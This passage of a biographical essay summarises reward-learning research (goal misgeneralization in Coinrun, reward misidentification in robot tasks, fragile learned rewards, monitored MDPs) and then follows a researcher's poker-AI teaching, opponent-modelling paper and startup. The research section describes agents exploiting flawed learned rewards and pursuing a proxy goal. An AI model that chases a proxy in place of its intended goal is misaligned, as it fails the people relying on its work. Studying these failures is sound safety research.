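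High accuracy can also go with bad agents when the code works. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 ranked pairs of runs. Daniel Brown of the T-REX paper was one of the researchers. They compared agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one:

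| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the worse agent scored higher on the learned reward, so the problem was the reward, not the agent's training. In the feeding task, most runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon in that direction was good, but not where to stop, so it gave even more reward when the spoon went behind the patient's head. The test pairs came from the same kinds of runs as the training pairs, so they rarely revealed this mistake. It appeared when the agent, in maximizing the reward, reached situations that the data did not cover.

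### Agents that learn the wrong goal from the right reward

A team from the camp's fifth edition used Coinrun to study a related problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) asked what agents learn when the reward itself is correct. They thank Chiswick for helping to adapt the code that trained the agents, and list him among the camp's organisers.

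Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and gave a reward of 10 for reaching it. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

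An agent heading right will still run into many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels and reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. The baseline, or how often an agent gets the coin without aiming for it, was 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, the part of a PPO agent that predicts future reward during training. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and highest beside the end wall, but whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value.

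The same thing happened in other games. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was worthwhile. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys.

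More varied training helped, as long as it separated the real goal from the substitute. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in Coinrun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The thousands of original training layouts had not been enough because the coin was at the end of every one.

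These experiments are relevant to the last step of the 2020 procedure, in which new agents trained on the reward models. An agent trained on even a perfect reward model could still learn the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues used the true reward, so they did not test whether a learned reward generalizes.

### Reward models that fail with a new agent

Two years later, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Adam Gleave, who had sent the 2020 team his code for EPIC, was a co-author. The 2023 researchers first trained an agent and a reward model together, using a method close to that of Christiano and colleagues. They then froze the reward model and trained a second agent on it from scratch. They call it a relearning failure when the second agent does badly on the true reward.

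Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. A program supplied the preferences based on the true reward. The researchers varied the first agent's total training from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five new agents.

Longer training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. With eight million steps, most of the clips showed good play, and McKinney and colleagues think the reward models therefore learned little about a beginner's clumsy behaviour. They traced a failure more directly in a small grid world with two rooms. The first agent stayed in one room, and some reward models predicted high rewards in the other, where they had little data. New agents trained on a single model were inconsistent, and some earned almost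 nothing. When trained on the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the first one, because the false high rewards were smaller.

The effect did not appear in an even simpler grid world. Longer training there did not make the new agents noticeably worse, although the reward models moved further from the true reward, as measured by EPIC.

The 2020 team had run the same kind of test by training new agents on its finished reward models. McKinney and colleagues never changed the environment, so their results show that a reward model can fail this test even without new levels. The results also suggest that switching to the older method might not have saved the project, because that method stops correcting the reward model before a new agent starts training.

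### Rewards for things never seen in training

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) is the closest recent test of the original question. A monitored Markov decision process is a task in which the agent does not always see its reward, for example because the person giving feedback has left the room. In the paper's example, a robot waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. Its reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

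In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, and a reward model trained on that half predicted the rewards in the other half. The robot watered plants properly on both sides. Mohammedalamen and Bowling divided the model's average squared error on the unseen rewards by its error on the seen ones and got 1.004, so the predictions were almost as accurate where the robot had no feedback.

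Then they added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different. The ratio of errors rose to more than two billion. It was this large partly because the model made almost no errors on the visible rewards, but the model was also wrong about the cacti, and the robot acted on that mistake.

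To address this, they made the robot cautious. They trained 500 reward models and used a variant of CFR, the poker algorithm. In each round, it draws N of the models and improves the robot's strategy according to the k models that give it the lowest scores. They tested it in a room where the robot could learn about plants and cacti, but whose unmonitored half also held unfamiliar plants. An ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode. With k = 1 and N = 10, the cautious robot watered that type about a fifth as often and watered the familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary robot did.

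These results partly answer the 2020 question. A learned reward can carry over very well to new situations made of familiar things, but fail badly when something new carries a penalty. The task was much easier than the team's, though, because the reward model learned from exact rewards instead of rankings, and from a simple grid instead of video game screens. These results also don't explain Fruitbot, where the reward models missed penalties even though the training data contained them.

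## Teaching poker AI and modelling opponents, 2020–2025

The first chapters of Chiswick's *AI Poker Tutorial* were online by July 2020, the month the camp team wrote its draft. From then on, most of his poker work was teaching. His teaching and a 2022 research paper shifted from perfect play to beating opponents who make mistakes.

### The tutorial

The early chapters of the tutorial cover game theory, regret and Kuhn poker, with some Python code for the game. Most of the later chapters, on abstraction, deep learning and games with several players, contain only headings.

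The tutorial explains why poker needs different methods from chess. In a game where both players can see everything, a program can work backwards from the end, finding the best last move in each position, then the best move before it, and so on. A poker player cannot do this, because the same move may win against one hidden card and lose against another.

It also shows how to shrink the 64 × 64 table of complete plans for Kuhn poker. A complete plan specifies an action even in situations that the player's own earlier choices rule out. The smaller version gives each sequence of a player's own actions a probability instead. A first player who checks an ace may later have to call or fold, so these probabilities must satisfy

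P(check, then call) + P(check, then fold) = P(check).

Kuhn poker has 12 such probabilities per player, so a 12 × 12 table replaces the larger one. The saving increases with the size of the game, because one more two-way decision doubles the number of complete plans but adds only two sequences.

In another example, a learner using regret matching plays against an opponent with a fixed strategy of rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The learner's best reply is to play paper every time, which wins an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game. In the simulations, the learner sometimes found this strategy at once and sometimes took much longer. Regret matching, which leads CFR to an equilibrium when both sides use it, can therefore also exploit an opponent who never adapts.

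### Modelling opponents in three-player Kuhn poker

Chiswick's plan for the tutorial's chapter on exploiting opponents was a single line, "Paper with Sam". Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) addressed that subject in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. They wanted a program that could win more against two opponents than an equilibrium strategy would, without records of the opponents' past play or expert advice about the game.

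They tested it on three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a jack to the deck. Players show their cards only if at least two remain at the end.

Those hidden cards make opponents hard to model. In rock-paper-scissors, a program can simply count how often the opponent plays each action. In poker, when an opponent bets and everyone else folds, the program never learns whether the bet was a bluff. Ganzfried and colleagues dealt with this by comparing a set of possible strategies with everything the program could see:

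1. Take a known equilibrium strategy as the starting guess for each opponent in each of the three seats. Raise any probability below 5% to 5%, and lower any above 95% to 95%, so that the program never treats an action as impossible.
2. Draw ten random variations on that strategy for each opponent and seat, and give them all equal weight.
3. Play an equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands. After each hand, multiply the weight of each variation by the probability of what happened if the opponent had played that way, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
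4. From hand 101, average the variations according to their weights to get a model of each opponent. Play whatever earns the most against the models, and keep updating the weights.

The third step updates the weights using Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two variations, identical except that one bets a jack 10% of the time and the other 50%. The opponent bets, and turns over a jack at the end of the hand. The weights change from one half each to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6 and 5/6, and the estimated bluffing frequency rises from 30% to 43%. If the card stays hidden, the program adds up the probabilities for every card the opponent could have held, so the hand still provides some evidence. With two opponents, the program keeps a weight for each of the 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of variations, because every hand is evidence about both players.

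The random variations come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is commonly used to draw sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameters are the starting probabilities multiplied by a constant, which the researchers set to 4. A larger constant keeps the variations closer to the starting strategy.

The opponents were ten bots that students had written for a class project and three exact equilibrium strategies. The students had used neural networks, CFR, handwritten rules and opponent models of their own. Every possible group of three players met in ten matches of 3,000 hands. Each match ran six times with the same cards, once for each seating order, to reduce the effect of luck. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different starting guess, in which opponents choose at random. The results are in thousandths of a chip per hand:

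| Player | Starting from an equilibrium | Starting from random play |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent-modelling program | 48 | −54 |
| Three equilibrium strategies | 37, 35 and 30 | 47, 44 and 40 |
| Best student bot | 34 | 46 |
| Worst student bot | −172 | −175 |

The program came first when its starting guess was the equilibrium, by a margin far larger than the standard errors, which were at most 0.6. The equilibrium strategies came second, third and sixth. The program finished second to last when its starting guess was random play.

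The starting guess probably mattered so much because ten variations are very few. A strategy for one seat consists of 16 separate probabilities, one for each combination of four cards and four betting situations, so ten random strategies are unlikely to include one close to a competent opponent's. The program then chooses the closest of ten poor matches and tries to exploit weaknesses that the opponent doesn't have. Variations around an equilibrium at least resemble sensible play. Results also improved steadily with more variations, which is consistent with this explanation, though the running time in a three-player game grows with the square of their number.

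Other settings mattered less. The win rate stayed between 44.5 and 48.5 with any Dirichlet constant between 1 and 8. The program did about as well with no equilibrium phase as with one of 200 hands, so it needed very little time to find something to exploit. Ganzfried and colleagues expected larger games to need a longer equilibrium phase.

The result is good evidence that modelling opponents can beat equilibrium play in a mixed field, but some features of the test helped the program. The worst student bot accounted for nearly two thirds of all chips lost. The strategy used as the starting guess was also one of the three equilibrium opponents. The method assumes that opponents do not change how they play. Some of the student bots may have adapted, but the researchers did not report the program's results against those bots separately.

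More data also cannot fully correct the model. After a million hands, the program could estimate the best-fitting mixture of its ten variations very accurately, but the opponent's real strategy might not be among the possible mixtures. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) makes the broader criticism that existing approaches fail to model even unchanging opponents accurately in small two-player games.

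### Why Chiswick thought poker was worth teaching

In the interview with McKenzie, Chiswick argued that poker can make people better at reasoning for three reasons. Players learn to think in terms of expected value, the average result of a decision across all its possible outcomes. They learn to control their emotions, because a player who is too angry about the previous hand can know the best play and still not make it. They also learn to pay attention, whether to an opponent's statistics online or to heavy breathing across a table. Chiswick's own attention had quickly failed when he took on too much during his record month in 2009.

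Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who became Chiswick's partner in the teaching projects, was unconvinced at first. Rheingans-Yoo had worked at the trading firm Jane Street and helped run its intern training. Rheingans-Yoo's *Poker is a bad game for teaching epistemics* (2024) argues that poker is a slow way to learn to judge evidence and make decisions. Good players fold about three quarters of their hands at once and then wait. At 30 hands an hour, with 5% reaching a showdown, the table sees only about two players' cards an hour. Beginners therefore rarely find out whether they were right for the right reasons. The post recommends Figgie, a card-trading game Jane Street invented for its interns, where a player might see 36 opponents' hands in an hour.

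The two met at a conference in Berkeley in June 2024, where Chiswick changed Rheingans-Yoo's mind about the order in which to teach poker. Players usually learn equilibrium strategy first and treat exploiting opponents as an advanced skill. Rheingans-Yoo came to think that this order makes sense for someone trying to lose less money at a strong table, but is backwards for someone who wants to learn to reason. In this view, working out what another player believes, and how that player is wrong, is the more useful exercise, and beginners can start on it while still making many mistakes in their own play.

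Writing bots also addresses several of the original complaints. Bots play thousands of hands without waiting, and a programmer who runs the game can look at every card afterwards. But bots never get angry, so writing one gives little practice in the emotional control that Chiswick also valued. A former professional who commented on the post thought this control was the most valuable thing poker teaches and much harder to teach than a winning strategy. The same player had spent thousands of hours on poker but found that its lessons rarely helped elsewhere.

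### The 2024 course and hackathons

Chiswick and Rheingans-Yoo ran a free five-week course in San Francisco from July 15 to August 15, 2024. Chiswick called it AI Poker Lab and used the name Poker Camp for their wider series of in-person events. Each week the students wrote a bot for a harder game, beginning with Kuhn poker and ending with Royal Hold'em, the 20-card game from Chiswick's thesis. Every bot then played every other bot.

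The organisers found that going straight into a competition did not satisfy students enough, so they added a series of increasingly strong practice bots for them to beat first. They also put deliberately flawed bots into the competition itself. Chiswick told McKenzie that without these, whoever had best programmed the equilibrium algorithm would usually win.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how flawed bots change the contest. Against a bot that picks rock half the time, always playing paper earns about 250 points over 1,000 rounds. The equilibrium bot would typically finish within about 26 points of zero, which protects it from doing badly but leaves it behind anyone who finds the flaw.

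Because an opponent can answer paper with scissors, a more cautious bot could play paper with probability q and the equilibrium mix the rest of the time. On average, it would win 0.25q a round against the flawed bot and lose q a round against an opponent who always plays scissors. If those are the only two possible opponents, favouring paper is profitable on average only when the chance of facing the flawed bot is above 80%. A student therefore has to judge the strength of the evidence for a flaw before deciding how far to exploit it.

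Counting a bot's actions may not reveal a flaw in its play. A bot that repeats rock, paper, scissors in a fixed cycle uses each action a third of the time, but anyone who notices the cycle can then win every round.

The third of the course's six practical exercises was to build a rock-paper-scissors bot that would win as much as possible from players who were not quite random. In September 2024, Chiswick and Rheingans-Yoo held two one-day hackathons on the game, in New York and online. At the September 17 event, participants faced five rounds of progressively harder bots, beginning with ones that always played the same action. Chiswick said people often began by asking what the point was, since the game is solved and boring, but became interested once they knew some of the bots were flawed. He also pointed out that DeepMind had proposed rock-paper-scissors as an AI benchmark the year before.

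The practice bots also helped students cooperate. McKenzie, who had worked on a programming game called Starfighter, suggested that students who compete only with each other have a reason to keep their ideas secret, while those who also face the organisers' bots can share what they find and help one another fix mistakes. Chiswick agreed that this had worked well in the course.

### The Expected Value Foundation and Overbet

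By late 2024, the two partners had divided their plans between two organisations. The Expected Value Foundation housed the Poker Camp courses and other non-profit projects for teaching through games. Overbet was a startup named after bets larger than the pot, which poker programs had made respectable.

Overbet's pitch deck, *Competition arena for AI game agents*, proposes an online arena where people would enter their bots in games for real money, starting with poker. Free daily rock-paper-scissors challenges and formats that need little code would attract beginners. In some games, people would play together with bots and make only the biggest decisions. As in the course, flawed bots would be central, because they turn a game with a known equilibrium back into an unsolved problem. The plan depended on cash prizes being legal. The founders expected a written legal opinion that they would be,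 on the grounds that contests between bots over many hands are games of skill.

Most of this was still a proposal. When Chiswick spoke to McKenzie, Overbet's site had a few experiments in modelling poker. The deck quotes enthusiastic participants, including one who described a hackathon as a cross between a coding-practice site and an escape room. These comments are evidence that people enjoyed the events, but not that their reasoning improved.

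### Opponent modelling and language models

Chiswick thought AI research had neglected opponent modelling, the skill that poker lessons usually leave until last. He told McKenzie that from about 2007 to 2019, most work on poker had tried to get as close as possible to equilibrium play. Interest fell once programs had beaten professionals at tables with several players. Most work on opponent modelling dealt with simplified cases, such as an opponent who never changes strategy. The method in his own 2022 paper also assumes a fixed strategy. He thought newer AI techniques might make it possible to model opponents who adapt during play.

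He had seen little crossover between poker research and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some appeared the following year, when *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models much the same task that Chiswick had set his students. Each model wrote a poker bot and improved it over five rounds, and the bots then played each other in a six-player round robin. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The stronger models generally wrote balanced or aggressive bots, while the weaker ones wrote more defensive bots.

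Language models did much worse when they had to handle a hand of poker directly. In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* (2025), Nate Silver asked OpenAI's o3 model to simulate a hand of no-limit hold'em with eight players who had $5,000 each, and reported that it got almost everything wrong. The two results are compatible, because a model that can write a competent program doesn't have to keep track of the cards and bets itself. One simulated hand is very little evidence, and both tests used models from 2025, so neither is a good guide to later ones. Neither test addresses the problem that interested Chiswick most, which was how to recognise an opponent's weaknesses during play and adjust to them.

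### Support for AI safety after 2020

After 2020, Chiswick worked mainly on games, apart from helping with the camp's next edition. The Overbet deck mentions one idea close to AI safety, interpretability research on models trained on games (studying how they work internally), but only in a closing list of things the founders had been thinking about.

Chiswick's record on Manifund, a charitable funding site, lists $600 in donations to four projects from 2024 onwards. The largest was $385 for a series of 52 videos and podcasts explaining AI alignment. He gave $100 to help finish a documentary about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The other two were $65 for a project on anonymous coordination and $50 for Adjacent News.

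Chiswick died in January 2025, a few weeks after the interview with McKenzie.
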